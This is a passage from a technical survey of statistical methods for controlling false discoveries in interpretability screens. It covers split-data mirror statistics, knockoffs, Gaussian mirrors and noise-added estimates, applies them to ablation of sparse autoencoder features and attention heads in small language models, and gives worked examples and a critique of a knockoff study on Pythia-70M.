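This closely follows the method of Zou and colleagues, who test whether each of many averages is zero and use the product of the two halves' t-statistics. Dividing by the standard error keeps candidates with erratic effects from dominating both ends of the ranking. The procedure takes the same number of model runs as BH on the same prompts.

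As with sign flips, prompts that share a source must stay together, so all 20 of Guo, Li and Chen's sentences about a country belong in the same half. Otherwise both halves would contain the same countries, and the estimated effect of a null feature that happens to matter for several of them would tend to have the same sign in both.

A researcher may want only the features whose ablation lowers the score. Zou and colleagues offer a one-sided version that subtracts the matches in the unwanted direction from the mismatches. It assumes that no real effects go in that direction, which is doubtful for ablation. If ablation lowers the score for 400 candidates above t and raises it for another 60, and 40 candidates lie below −t, the estimate is (40 − 60)/400, or −5%, which is impossible. Halving the mismatches is safer, because null matches should be equally common in both directions if the estimates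 from both halves are symmetric around zero. Leaving out the added 1, this gives 20/400, or 5%.

### Clipped scores and features that rarely fire

Clipping scores at 0 and 1 can destroy the symmetry. Suppose ablating a null feature changes the score by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and the researcher replaces negative changes with 0. The average is then about 0.05 in both halves, so M is about +0.10 under the sum. No candidate can have a negative M, so the estimated FDP without the added 1 is zero at every cutoff, and the rule reports every candidate with a nonzero average in both halves. Computing M from the unclipped changes avoids this problem.

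Features that rarely fire cause a milder problem. If a feature fires on only three of 200 prompts, all three will land in the same half about a quarter of the time. The other half's estimate is then zero, so M is zero and the feature cannot pass. Features that never fire also have M = 0 and do not affect the estimated FDP, so the researcher does not need to remove them first.

Having few active prompts limits mirror statistics as well as BH. Suppose every feature fires on ten prompts, five in each half, and ablation always changes the score by the same amount, in a random direction if the feature is null. A null feature then has a 2/1,024 chance of reaching the highest possible M and the same chance of reaching the lowest, so about 63 of the 32,440 null features reach each extreme. Even if all 328 causal features reach the highest value, the estimated FDP is 63/391, or 16%, so no features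 are selected at a target of 10%. BH would not select any either.

Rare but large effects also make the changes skewed. For example, ablating the earlier null feature raises the score by 9 on a tenth of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. If the researcher splits 20 prompts in half, the two average changes have the same sign in 19.1% of samples and opposite signs in 18.4%. In the remaining samples, at least one average is zero.

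The signs balance well overall in this example, but a screen reports only candidates with a large M, and the signs can be less balanced at large magnitudes. Zou and colleagues proved that the FDR is at most q(1 + 4ε) if the probability that a null candidate's M is positive, given the magnitude of M and the other candidates' results, is always within ε of one half. With ε = 0.05 and a target q of 10%, the bound is 12%.

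They also propose a correction for skewness, using a second statistic that divides both halves' averages by the standard error from the first half. When the data are skewed, the original statistic makes the estimated FDP too low and the second makes it too high, so the difference between the two estimates shows how much to adjust. Using the second statistic alone is simpler and slightly stricter.

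### When removing almost anything does harm

Ablation can damage the output no matter what the researcher removes. When Huang drew random sets of five heads from the same layers as the heads chosen for copying, 90% of the sets had average effects between 0.001 and 0.098, so ablating nearly all the sets did some harm.

Suppose that ablating any ordinary head lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.03 on average, with a standard error of 0.03 in each half of the data. The two estimates for a head then have the same sign 73% of the time, or 96% of the time with four times as many prompts. Selecting these heads is correct under the point null hypothesis, but the list would be useless to someone looking for heads that matter more than others. Huang's ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical on the two halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so selection with a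 mirror statistic would probably have included most of the model's heads.

One response is to subtract the effect of a random control from the candidate's effect on each prompt. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* collects the necessary data by running each sentence unmodified, with the chosen features ablated, and with a random set of the same size ablated. Subtraction removes the damage common to all candidates, but ablating an ordinary head still does slightly more or less harm than ablating the average one. With enough prompts, this small difference appears in both halves of the data, so M is positive again.

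One solution, which does not split the prompts, is to count controls, treating an ordinary candidate as one more draw from them. Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, count the number k of m draws from the null distribution that are at least as extreme as the observed result. If a candidate is like its controls, k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m, so k and m − k are equally likely. The number of candidates with k near m is therefore an estimate of the number of false discoveries among those with k near 0.

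The method still needs many controls. With 99 per candidate, about 324 of the 32,440 null features would have k = 0, nearly as many as the 328 causal features. With 9,999 per candidate, only about three would. Perets and Mannor reduce the number of draws by pooling information across related hypotheses. Pooling makes the symmetry only approximate, but they derive conditions under which the FDR exceeds its target only slightly.

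### Testing for a minimum effect

A minimum-effect null hypothesis, which states that the effect is no larger than δ, needs a different statistic. A feature with an effect of exactly δ is null, but its estimates from the two halves centre on δ instead of zero, so they usually have the same sign.

Subtracting δ from the magnitude of each estimate and setting negative results to zero does not help. If a feature's effect is exactly δ, both estimates exceed δ a quarter of the time, making M positive. A negative M requires one estimate above δ and the other below −δ, which is very unlikely when δ is large compared with the standard error.

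It works better to let the first half choose a direction and the second half test the size. Let s be the sign of b₁, and define

u = s·b₂ − δ, and M = sign(u) · f(|b₁|, |u|).

With δ = 0.05, estimates of 0.30 and 0.26 give u = 0.21 and, using the sum, M = +0.51. Estimates of 0.08 and 0.03 give u = −0.02 and M = −0.10, even though both estimates are positive. If b₂ has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, a null candidate's M is at least as likely to be below −t as above t for every t. The estimated FDP therefore tends to be too high rather than too low.

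The product or the minimum is a better choice of f here than the sum. A feature with almost no effect has u close to −0.05, so with the sum its M is about −0.05 or lower. Thousands of such features would make the estimated FDP high at any small cutoff. With the product, a tiny b₁ makes M close to zero.

### Null candidates that share prompts

The rule works because positive and negative mirror statistics roughly balance among the null candidates within a single study. If all the null estimates were perfectly correlated, an unusual batch of prompts in each half would push all of that half's null estimates in the same direction. The signs from the two halves would then match for every null candidate or for none. In half of all studies they would all match, leaving almost no negative values, and the rule would select nearly every candidate.

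Reversing the direction of a feature's effect flips the sign of both of its estimates, which leaves M unchanged, so it does not help if ablating some features raises the score while ablating others lowers it.

Real SAE features are far from this extreme because most of them rarely fire together. Dai and colleagues' condition allows many weak correlations and some strong ones, but not a constant correlation between all the null candidates' mirror statistics. Their method still performed well in simulations where all the variables were equally correlated. This gives little reassurance about ablation studies, because regression separates the contributions of correlated variables, while the averages from an ablation study keep whatever correlation the per-prompt changes have. For example, if 50 variables all have pairwise correlations of 0.5, their estimated regression coefficients have pairwise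 correlations of only −0.02.

Simulations by Zou and colleagues are closer to the ablation case because they test plain averages. With correlations of up to 0.8 between neighbouring variables, the version corrected for skewness kept the FDR reasonably close to its target in most settings. But the correlations weakened with distance along the list, so no common factor affected all the variables.

*False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) describes a method that models the correlations when estimating effects from the first half, then discards unpromising candidates and tests the rest on the second half. The paper gives an upper limit on the FDR under general dependence. The method could suit a screen in which many features respond to the same few prompts, although the researcher would have to estimate the correlations from limited data.

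### What splitting costs

Splitting the data loses less power than one might expect, because both halves contribute to the final score. In the running example of 328 equally strong causal features among 32,768, BH with a target of 10% finds about 59 of them on average. A rough calculation for the sum statistic also gives about 59, or about 52 with the added 1. This calculation assumes that the number of null candidates below −t equals its expected value, which is only six or seven at this cutoff. In a real screen there might be three or eleven, and the cutoff would change with that count.

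Zou and colleagues compared single tests with the same false positive rate on 50 or 100 observations. A test based on the product of two half-sample t-statistics always had less power than a t-test on all the data, but the difference was modest and tended to shrink as the sample grew. The product test had more power than a test that used only one half.

Splitting the data can be much more harmful in regression, where half the data may be too little to estimate thousands of coefficients. *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic* (2025) argues that this limits data splitting in small studies with many variables, and obtains its mirror statistic from a Bayesian analysis instead. An ablation study avoids this problem because it estimates each effect separately.

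More seriously, the list depends on how the prompts happen to fall into halves. Dai and colleagues simulated two candidates with p-values of 0.020 and 0.021 on the full data. A single split ranked them in the wrong order almost half the time, and larger samples did not help.

Their remedy, multiple data splitting, combines many random splits:

1. Split the prompts, say, 50 times and make a list of discoveries each time.
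2. In each split, give every listed candidate a weight of one divided by the length of the list, and every other candidate a weight of zero. A candidate's inclusion rate is its average weight over all the splits.
3. Discard candidates from the lowest inclusion rate upwards, as long as the discarded rates add up to no more than q.
4. Report the rest.

For example, five candidates might have inclusion rates of 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.06. With a target of 10%, the method discards only the last, because discarding the fourth as well would bring the sum of the discarded rates to 0.15. If the discarded candidates were exactly the null ones, the sum of their rates would be the average FDP of the 50 lists.

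The guarantee for multiple splitting requires that causal candidates almost always have higher inclusion rates than null ones, which may not hold for weak effects. In the simulations, multiple splitting usually had a lower FDR and more power than a single split, and its power changed little after about 50 splits. For simple averages and large samples, it ranks candidates in almost the same order as their ordinary p-values. In an ablation study, it needs no further model runs, because the researcher can store the change for every prompt and average the stored changes again for each split.

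Very short lists can distort the inclusion rate. Suppose three splits produce lists of 1, 49 and 50 candidates. A candidate that appears only in the first list has an inclusion rate of 1/3, while one that appears only in the third has a rate of 1/150. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting for Testing-after-Clustering* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2024) instead divides the number of times a candidate appears by the total length of all the lists, which gives both candidates a rate of 1/100.

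When researchers sort each half of the data separately into two unlabelled groups, the first group in one half may correspond to the second group in the other, which gives every real difference opposite signs in the two halves. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues multiply b₁ by b₂ for every candidate, add up the products, and reverse the sign of every M if the total is negative. An interpretability researcher would need this correction when comparing feature activations between two clusters of prompts found separately in each half, but not for ordinary ablation, where the direction of the change is fixed.

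### Using prior knowledge to choose the split

An equal split is not always best. *PRADAS* (Guo, Lin and Liu, 2026) treats a mirror statistic as a guess followed by a check. The first part of the data, together with any prior knowledge, gives a guess at the effect's sign, and the second part shows whether it was right. M is positive if the guess was right and negative if it was wrong, and its size reflects confidence in the guess.

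For a null candidate, the guess is right half the time no matter how the researcher made it. A bad prior therefore does not invalidate the FDR guarantee, which again holds when there are many weakly dependent candidates. A bad prior can reduce power, however, and Guo, Lin and Liu show that rankings based on a wrong prior may be less accurate than rankings based on the plain sum. The confidence score must not use the sizes of other candidates' effects in the second part, because these can be correlated with the sign being checked.

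If earlier work already suggests that ablating a feature lowers the score, guessing the direction of the effect takes few prompts, and most of the prompts can be used to check the guess. PRADAS chooses the split separately for each candidate. In the simulations, it started with 10% of the data in the first part and tried larger shares, up to 80%, until a larger share was no longer expected to improve the result. The decision to stop uses only data already in the first part, so the sign of a null candidate's estimate in the remaining data is still random.

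One simulation had 1,000 candidates, 20 observations for each, and a target false discovery rate of 10%. When the prior share of null candidates was 60% but the true share was 85%, a method that relied on each candidate's estimated probability of being null clearly exceeded the target. PRADAS did not, and the two methods had comparable power across the four settings.

### Simulations against BH and knockoffs

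The simulations by Zou and colleagues are the closest available guide to ablation effects, because each candidate has one average that may or may not be zero. Zou and colleagues tested 5,000 independent candidates, 5% of them with real effects, at a target FDR of 20%, and repeated each setting 200 times. Each cell in the table gives the actual FDR, then the share of real effects found.

| Distribution of the measurements | Observations | BH | Mirror statistic | Mirror statistic corrected for skewness |
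|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, heavy tails | 50 | 16.6%, 52.1% | 19.7%, 53.8% | 17.8%, 51.6% |
| Strongly skewed | 50 | 37.2%, 85.5% | 32.2%, 81.5% | 19.4%, 63.1% |
| Strongly skewed | 100 | 30.2%, 84.4% | 27.3%, 81.4% | 20.8%, 75.2% |

The three methods performed about equally well on symmetric data. On skewed data, BH and the plain mirror statistic far exceeded the target false discovery rate, and only the corrected mirror statistic stayed near it. BH used p-values from a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for skewed samples of this size. A bootstrap method that estimated the null distribution from all the candidates together did about as well as the corrected mirror statistic but took more than 200 times as long in most settings.

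Dai and colleagues compared their multiple-splitting method with knockoffs in simulated regressions with 800 observations and 2,000 variables. The number of variables that mattered was 50 when the variables were normally distributed and 70 when they had heavy tails. The target FDR was 10%, and results were averaged over 50 runs. All the methods controlled the FDR when the variables were normally distributed. Multiple splitting had more power when the variables were strongly correlated or the effects weak, while knockoffs had more when the correlations were weaker or the effects stronger. When the variables had heavy tails but the knockoffs assumed a normal distribution, knockoffs exceeded the target FDR and multiple splitting did not. A version of BH that combined p-values from 50 splits was too cautious, with an FDR close to zero.

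They also searched for HIV mutations linked to resistance against 13 drugs and checked the results against lists of known mutations. At a target false discovery rate of 20%, multiple splitting did best for seven drugs, and the knockoff filter found no mutations for three.

These comparisons with knockoffs come from data in which nobody could change one variable while holding the others fixed, so the methods had to separate correlated variables statistically. An ablation separates them directly, so the results are more relevant to screens that look for associations between feature activations and the model's output than to screens that use ablations.

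## Artificial copies of features: knockoffs and Gaussian mirrors

Splitting the prompts gives two independent estimates of each effect, but each uses only half the data. Knockoffs and Gaussian mirrors keep the prompts together and replace the second estimate with an artificial variable that has no link of its own to the outcome. A real feature has to beat this variable to count as a discovery.

Statisticians designed both methods for regression, where each row of a table is an observation and the task is to find the columns that help explain an outcome. In interpretability, a row can be a prompt, a column can hold the activations of one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, and the outcome can be a label such as "positive review".

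### Competitors with the same correlations

Shuffling a feature's activations across prompts is the easiest way to make a competitor, but it can fail when features are correlated. Suppose the label depends on feature A, and feature B is related to the label only because it often fires with A. A shuffled copy of B no longer correlates with A, so B can look more useful than its copy. A knockoff of B correlates with A as strongly as B does, so it can stand in for A equally well.

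Knockoffs have to meet two conditions:

- Swapping any set of features with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
- Given the real features, the knockoffs are independent of the label. Generating them without looking at the labels is enough to ensure this.

A feature is null in this setting if the label is independent of it given all the other features. The researcher fits one model to the features and knockoffs together and measures how important each column is, for example by its regression coefficient. With Z for the feature's importance and Z̃ for its knockoff's, the score is

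W = |Z| − |Z̃|.

Swapping any set of null features with their knockoffs flips the signs of their scores W but does not change the distribution of the data. Conditional on the magnitudes of the scores, the signs of the null scores are therefore independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, however strongly the features are correlated. Split-data mirror statistics lack this property, so their guarantee requires weak dependence.

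The knockoff+ rule reports every feature with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

This controls the false discovery rate (FDR) at q for any number of features. The Model-X version of knockoffs requires no assumption about how the label depends on the features, but the researcher has to know the features' joint distribution.

For features with a Gaussian (normal) distribution, a standard formula builds each knockoff by combining the real columns with fresh noise. Strong correlations limit how different a knockoff can be from its original. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.5, the formula can make each knockoff uncorrelated with its own feature. If their correlation is 0.9 and both are treated alike, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own feature. A real feature then has difficulty scoring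 higher than its knockoff. Xing, Zhao and Liu (2019), in *Controlling False Discovery Rate Using Gaussian Mirrors*, describe the resulting loss of power as substantial when high correlations are widespread.

### A knockoff screen of Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar applied Model-X knockoffs to SAE features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. Estimating correlations between all 32,768 features would have required far more sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. Enkhbayar then fitted a logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero, to predict the label from these features and their 512 knockoffs.

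The scores ranged from −0.445 to 1.553. At a target of 10%, the cutoff was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower under the knockoff+ formula, because (11 + 1)/129 is 9.3% and (12 + 1)/129 is just over 10%.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that 75% are noise or spurious. The second figure does not follow, because a feature can miss the cutoff for lack of evidence. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Null features should split evenly between these two groups, so the surplus of 152 positive scores suggests that at least roughly 150 features are associated with the label. If a tenth of the 129 selected features are false, the selection includes only about 116 features that are associated with the label.

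The paper also describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading ones that capture spurious relationships. This explanation is unnecessary because the method relies on null features having negative scores half the time.

The reported measures of separation do not support the list either, because sorting features by score and cutting the list in two always produces a gap. The average selected score was 5.4 times the average size of a rejected one, and the standardised difference between the two groups (Cohen's d) was 1.79. If all 512 scores were random draws from a normal distribution, selecting the top 129 would give a Cohen's d of about 2.7 by the same formula.

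The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used to fit it. An ordinary least-squares classifier with 1,024 columns of pure noise should fit about 72% of 4,096 random labels. Enkhbayar's penalty reduces this kind of overfitting, so the features probably carry some information about sentiment, but only accuracy on new sentences would show how much. The paper is also inconsistent about which classifier reached 77.4%, which is reported in the main text for the one with all the features and knockoffs, but in a figure caption for one with only the selected features.

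### Gaussian copies of sparse activations

The FDR guarantee depends on the knockoffs being valid, and there is clear reason to doubt that they were. The paper claims not to assume normality, yet it builds the knockoffs from a Gaussian model. The feature with the third-highest score fires on 5.2% of the sentences and is exactly zero on the rest. Its knockoff includes Gaussian noise, so it is almost never exactly zero and can be negative, unlike an SAE activation. Swapping the two columns therefore changes the joint distribution, because they contain very different numbers of zeros.

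*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) analyses what happens when researchers must estimate the feature distribution. It compares the probability that a feature and its knockoff take the values a and b with the probability that they take b and a. Valid knockoffs make these probabilities equal for a null feature. For a sparse feature, a value of 0 with a knockoff value of 0.3 is common, but the reverse almost never occurs, so the ratio of the two probabilities has no upper limit.

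The true FDR might still be close to 10%, because regression coefficients depend mostly on means and correlations, which Gaussian knockoffs are built to copy. But those correlations were estimated from 4,096 sentences, which meant estimating more than 130,000 variances and covariances.

Researchers can test whether knockoffs are valid. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) trains a neural network to generate knockoffs and includes diagnostics that compare the data before and after features are swapped with their knockoffs. In an experiment with Gaussian variables, these diagnostics detected knockoffs built with the wrong correlation. Enkhbayar reports no such test.

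The list also depends on one random draw of the knockoffs (seed 2025). A different seed would give different scores and probably a somewhat different list. *Network knockoffs* (2026) describes a remedy by Ren and Barber that repeats the procedure with fresh knockoffs, converts each run's result into e-values, averages each feature's e-values across runs, and applies e-BH to the averages. In each run, a selected feature gets an e-value of m/(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t), where m is the total number of features, and the others get 0.

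In the Pythia-70M screen, the single run would give each selected feature an e-value of at least 512/12, or about 43. For a list of 129 features, e-BH requires e-values of about 40, so it would report the same features. A feature selected in only half of many such runs would have an average e-value of about 21, and e-BH would report it only if about 240 features had averages at least that high.

An FDR of 10% is an average over studies, so even valid knockoffs would not justify Enkhbayar's statement that at most 10% of these 129 discoveries are false. If an average of 11 null features pass the cutoff by chance, independently of one another, then 13 or more will pass in about three studies out of ten, and 13 is over 10% of 129. Nobody can count the false discoveries in this list because no ground truth exists for sentiment features in Pythia-70M.

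Choosing features by average activation does not bias the test, because the choice ignores the labels, but it affects which features get tested. Seven of the ten highest-scoring features fire on more than half of the sentences. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a related problem with ranking SAE features by how often they fire, which favoured features that are always on. Every feature the ranking returned as "most interpretable" had "the" as its top token.

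### Why knockoffs found nothing in GPT-2 small

At a target of 5%, Khera's e-BH procedure reported six of 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small, while Gaussian knockoffs reported none.

The cutoff alone could explain the empty list. Like the mirror rule with the added 1, knockoff+ at this target must report either at least 20 features or none. If only six of the 89 candidates matter, it will nearly always report none, however strong those six are.

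Khera's abstract specifies the Gaussian fit but not the cutoff. The original knockoff rule leaves out the added 1 and can report a single feature. Under that rule, an empty list would mean that the score furthest from zero was negative or that every score was zero. Either would be a real failure to detect the six features by association. At a target of 20%, knockoff+ needs only five discoveries, so both methods would have a chance of reporting features. Even then, they would measure different things, because Khera's e-values measure the effects of ablation.

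### Gaussian mirrors

A Gaussian mirror avoids modelling the joint distribution of the features. For a feature with activations x, the researcher draws a column z of standard normal noise and replaces x in the table with two columns, x + cz and x − cz. The noise goes into the recorded data, not into the language model. A regression on this pair and all the other features gives two coefficients, b₊ and b₋, and the mirror statistic is

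M = |b₊ + b₋| − |b₊ − b₋|.

If the feature matters, both coefficients should be close to half its true coefficient, so their sum should be large and their difference small. For example, coefficients of 0.21 and 0.17 give M = 0.38 − 0.04 = 0.34, while coefficients of 0.05 and −0.04 give M = 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. M is twice the split-data mirror statistic based on the minimum, with b₊ and b₋ in place of the estimates from the two halves of the data.

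The number c makes the two coefficients uncorrelated. Xing and colleagues proved that the right choice in a linear regression is

c = (length of the part of x that the other features do not explain) / (length of the same part of z).

If the other features explain 84% of a standardised feature's variance, c is about 0.4. An equivalent way to get M is to regress the outcome on x, cz and the other features, then subtract the size of cz's coefficient from the size of x's. The scaled noise cz then acts as a knockoff, and c ensures that chance affects both coefficients equally. If c were too large, cz's coefficient would be too small, and null features would too often have larger coefficients than cz.

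This argument requires no assumption about the distribution of x, so the many zeros in SAE activations are not a problem in themselves. It does require the outcome to be a linear function of the features plus normal errors, which a positive-or-negative label is not. The FDR guarantee also holds only as the number of features grows, and only if their mirror statistics are weakly dependent.

The basic Gaussian mirror method needs more observations than features and fits a separate regression for each feature. When there are more features than observations, Xing and colleagues first select variables with a penalised regression and then correct for that selection. They also use resampling to estimate, with a confidence interval, the number of false discoveries among, for example, the top 100 features. This would help a researcher who can run only 100 follow-up experiments.

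### Mirrors for neural networks

*Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks* (Xing, Gui and colleagues, 2020) replaces the regression with a neural network that predicts the outcome from the features. The method chooses c to minimise the dependence between x + cz and x − cz given the other features, using a measure that also captures nonlinear relationships. To measure the importance of an input, it multiplies the weights along each path from that input to the output and adds up the products. The totals for x + cz and x − cz take the place of b₊ and b₋.

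The individual version trains a new network for each feature, while the simultaneous version mirrors every feature at once and trains only one network. The tests used real genetic data from 292 tomato plants with simulated outcomes that depended on 30 genetic markers, so it was known which discoveries were false. They compared both versions, after an initial screening step, with DeepPINK, a knockoff method for neural networks. Each cell gives the actual FDR, then the power, over 20 repetitions at a target FDR of 20%.

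| Genetic markers | Individual mirrors | Simultaneous mirrors | DeepPINK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.1%, 89.3% | 13.1%, 69.0% | 18.2%, 60.7% |
| 500 | 15.6%, 96.4% | 12.9%, 58.6% | 20.9%, 40.3% |
| 1,000 | 22.9%, 94.2% | 28.1%, 52.0% | 14.5%, 49.0% |
| 2,000 | 29.6%, 86.4% | 34.7%, 57.7% | 24.4%, 45.3% |

Individual mirrors had by far the most power, but both mirror methods exceeded the target false discovery rate with 1,000 or more markers. Choosing c this way makes the pair as independent as possible, but some dependence may remain and make M somewhat asymmetric.

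Simulated outcomes would also be a good test of the Pythia-70M procedure. A researcher could keep the real SAE activations, generate labels from 50 chosen features, and count how many of the features the procedure selects are not among those 50.

Neural mirrors require training a network on the mirrored inputs, so an interpretability researcher would have to train a second network to predict a label from the language model's activations. A high score would mean that this second network relies on a feature, not that the language model does.

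### Two mirrors instead of one

Finding c is difficult outside linear regression. Wu, Yuan and Jiang (2026), in *Bi-Gaussian Mirrors for False Discovery Rate Control*, drop it and build two mirrored pairs for each feature from separate noise columns. Each pair gives a score, W₁ or W₂, equal to four times the absolute product of its two coefficients. The final statistic is

M = W₁ − γW₂, where γ = 1/(|b| + 1)^κ.

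Here b is the feature's coefficient in an ordinary fit without mirrors, and κ is a constant of at least 1. If b = 1 and κ = 1, each mirrored coefficient is about 0.5, so W₁ and W₂ are both about 1, γ is 0.5, and M is about 0.5. If b is close to zero, γ is close to 1 and M is close to zero. Because γ skews M towards positive values, the estimate of false discoveries counts the features with M below −t plus those with M between t and t/γ.

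The two scores are interchangeable for every feature, null or not, because they differ only in their random noise. Only γ, which comes from the ordinary coefficient, separates real features from null ones. A null feature whose coefficient happens to be large also gets a small γ and a positive M. The guarantee therefore depends on the estimated coefficients becoming accurate as the data grow, and is weaker in small samples. It also applies to a fixed κ, whereas the recommended algorithm tries several values and keeps the one that selects the most features.

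Wu and colleagues still report good results. One of their datasets resembles an SAE screen. It records the activity of 500 genes in 2,400 single cells and whether each cell had received a hormone drug. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, their method selected seven genes, all on a list of 25 with published links to the drug's receptor. Knockoffs selected five genes, three of them not on the list. Multiple data splitting selected 26, including 20 of the listed genes. The other six (23%) count as false discoveries by this measure, though they may just not have been studied.

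### Negative controls for interventions

All these methods test whether a feature is associated with an outcome given the other features. In the Pythia-70M screen, the outcome was the dataset's sentiment label, not anything the model produced, so a feature that responds to "awful" could pass even if no later layer used it. The screen also conditioned on only the other 511 features, so a feature could pass as a proxy for one of the 32,256 left out.

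The method can also miss causal features. If two features always fire together with equal strength, neither adds information about the label once the other is known, so both are null for knockoffs. Ablating either might still change the model's output.

Enkhbayar acknowledges that association does not imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions. Guo and colleagues cite Enkhbayar's study as an example of controlling selection errors without testing the effects of interventions. They prove that activations and outputs alone do not determine the effect of an intervention. This result applies to any score computed from activations and outputs, including W.

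For interventions, the counterpart of a knockoff is a second intervention that is equally large but aimed at nothing in particular. Ablating an SAE feature subtracts its activation times its direction. The control would subtract the same amount along a random direction, at the same positions in the same prompts. The score would be

W = |effect of ablating the feature| − |effect of the control|.

The null hypothesis is that the feature's direction has no more influence than a random draw from the same distribution as the control. Under this hypothesis, swapping the two directions changes only the sign of W, so the knockoff+ cutoff applies. The chance variation comes from the choice of directions, so sharing prompts across features does not make the signs dependent. However, the directions of null features must behave like independent draws, and near-duplicate features would violate this assumption.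 Each feature needs only one control, which doubles the number of ablations. This design still needs testing on real models.

The hard part is choosing the distribution of the random directions. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so a direction drawn uniformly would mostly point where they vary little, and an unimportant SAE feature might easily score higher. Random directions with the same covariance as the layer's activations would be a closer match.

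Other features from the same SAE are good controls for a group chosen in advance. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that ablating single-token features in Gemma-2-2B did significantly more damage than ablating size-matched random controls in all 26 layers with one family of SAEs and in 24 of 25 layers with another.

Such controls would not work in a screen of the whole SAE. With 328 causal features among 32,768, about 325 null features would have a causal feature as their control and score far below zero. About as many causal features would score far above zero, so the estimated false share would be close to 100%.

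How a feature is ablated also matters. An early run of the experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used one control per feature, matched only on firing rate, and erased everything along the feature's direction, including what other features contributed. Features passed the test at a rate of 46% and controls at 7%. After several revisions, including subtracting only the feature's own contribution, the rate for a single control per feature was 2%.

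Before relying on such a screen, a researcher could test it on features with no plausible role in the behaviour. If the controls are well matched, about half of these features should have larger effects than their controls.

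## Two independent estimates from one dataset by adding noise

A mirror statistic needs two independent estimates of each effect, and researchers usually get them by splitting the prompts in half. They can instead estimate each effect once from all the prompts, then make two versions of the estimate by adding random noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. With the right amount of noise, the two versions are independent.

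### How the noise cancels

Let b be a candidate's estimated effect. Assume that b has a normal distribution with a known variance σ², the square of its standard error. Draw a random number W from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance, choose a positive constant γ, and compute

u = b + γW and v = b − W/γ.

Both versions have the true effect as their mean. W is independent of b, so their covariance is

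Var(b) − γ × (1/γ) × Var(W) = σ² − σ² = 0.

Because u and v are jointly normal, their zero covariance implies that they are independent, which is not true of random variables in general. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (Rasines and Young, 2021) studied this construction as an alternative to data splitting.

The constant γ determines how the information is split between the two versions, u and v. The variance of u is σ²(1 + γ²) and that of v is σ²(1 + 1/γ²). With γ = 1, both variances are 2σ², and with γ = 1/2, they are 1.25σ² and 5σ².

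Suppose γ = 1 and the noise W is 0.03 for each of two candidates. If the first has b = 0.08, then u = 0.11 and v = 0.05. The signs match, so the mirror statistic M, using the sum, is +0.16. If the second has b = 0.02, then u = 0.05 and v = −0.01. The signs differ, so M = −0.06. In general, with γ = 1, M is 2|b| when the estimate is larger in magnitude than the noise and −2|W| when the noise is larger. With the minimum in place of the sum, M is |b| − |W|. This has the same form as a knockoff score, with the noise acting as an artificial null candidate that the real estimate must exceed in magnitude for M to be positive.

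### Halving the prompts also adds noise

An average over half the prompts has twice the variance of an average over all of them, so it is as precise as u or v at γ = 1. Other values of γ correspond to unequal splits. *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2023) showed that for identically distributed normal observations, γ matches a split that puts a share 1/(1 + γ²) of the data in the first part, which is 80% for γ = 1/2. The paper found no apparent advantage for either splitting or adding noise with such observations.

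The two methods even have the same algebra. Let b₁ and b₂ be the averages from the two halves, and let D be half the difference between them. Then

b₁ = b + D and b₂ = b − D.

For normal data, D is independent of b and has mean zero and variance σ², like W. Splitting the prompts in half therefore amounts to adding and subtracting noise that comes from the variation among the prompts. This noise automatically has the right variance, whereas the researcher has to supply the variance of W.

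For a plain average of per-prompt effects, adding noise therefore provides no more information than splitting the data. It doesn't make the list of discoveries more stable either, because redrawing the noise W changes the results about as much as making a new split does.

Adding noise is useful when the data can't be split, for instance when a researcher has only a published table of effects and standard errors. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which each of many candidates has only one measurement. An analyst who picks the candidate with the largest measurement has no second measurement of it, but adding noise produces a second version of every measurement.

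### When the assumed variance is too small

If the researcher underestimates the variance by 20%, the added noise has variance 0.8σ². At γ = 1, the covariance of u and v is then 0.2σ² and each has a variance of 1.8σ², so their correlation is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula.

With this correlation, a null candidate's two estimates have the same sign 53.5% of the time. The imbalance is greater among candidates with a large M, which are the only ones a screen reports. The table gives the expected numbers for the 32,440 null candidates of the running example. The cutoff applies to half the size of M, measured in true standard errors.

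| Cutoff | Null candidates on the positive side | Null candidates on the negative side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,370 | 15,070 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1,459 | 802 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 88 | 26 | 3.4 |
| 3.5 | 15 | 3 | 5.1 |

The mirror rule estimates the number of null candidates on the positive side from the negative side, so it now underestimates them badly. With 328 equally strong causal features and a target of 10%, the cutoff would be about 3.06. The rule would report about 131 causal features and 72 null ones, so 35% of the list would be false.

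A z-test followed by the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure would be wrong by the same amount if it used the same variance. BH calculates how many null estimates should exceed the cutoff, and the noise method counts how many random draws do. This undermines the case for using artificial noise with plain averages, because a mirror statistic is attractive when the researcher doesn't know how null estimates vary, and this method requires knowing that.

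If the assumed variance is 20% too large, the correlation between the two estimates is about −0.09. The false discovery rate (FDR) then stays below its target, but some power is lost.

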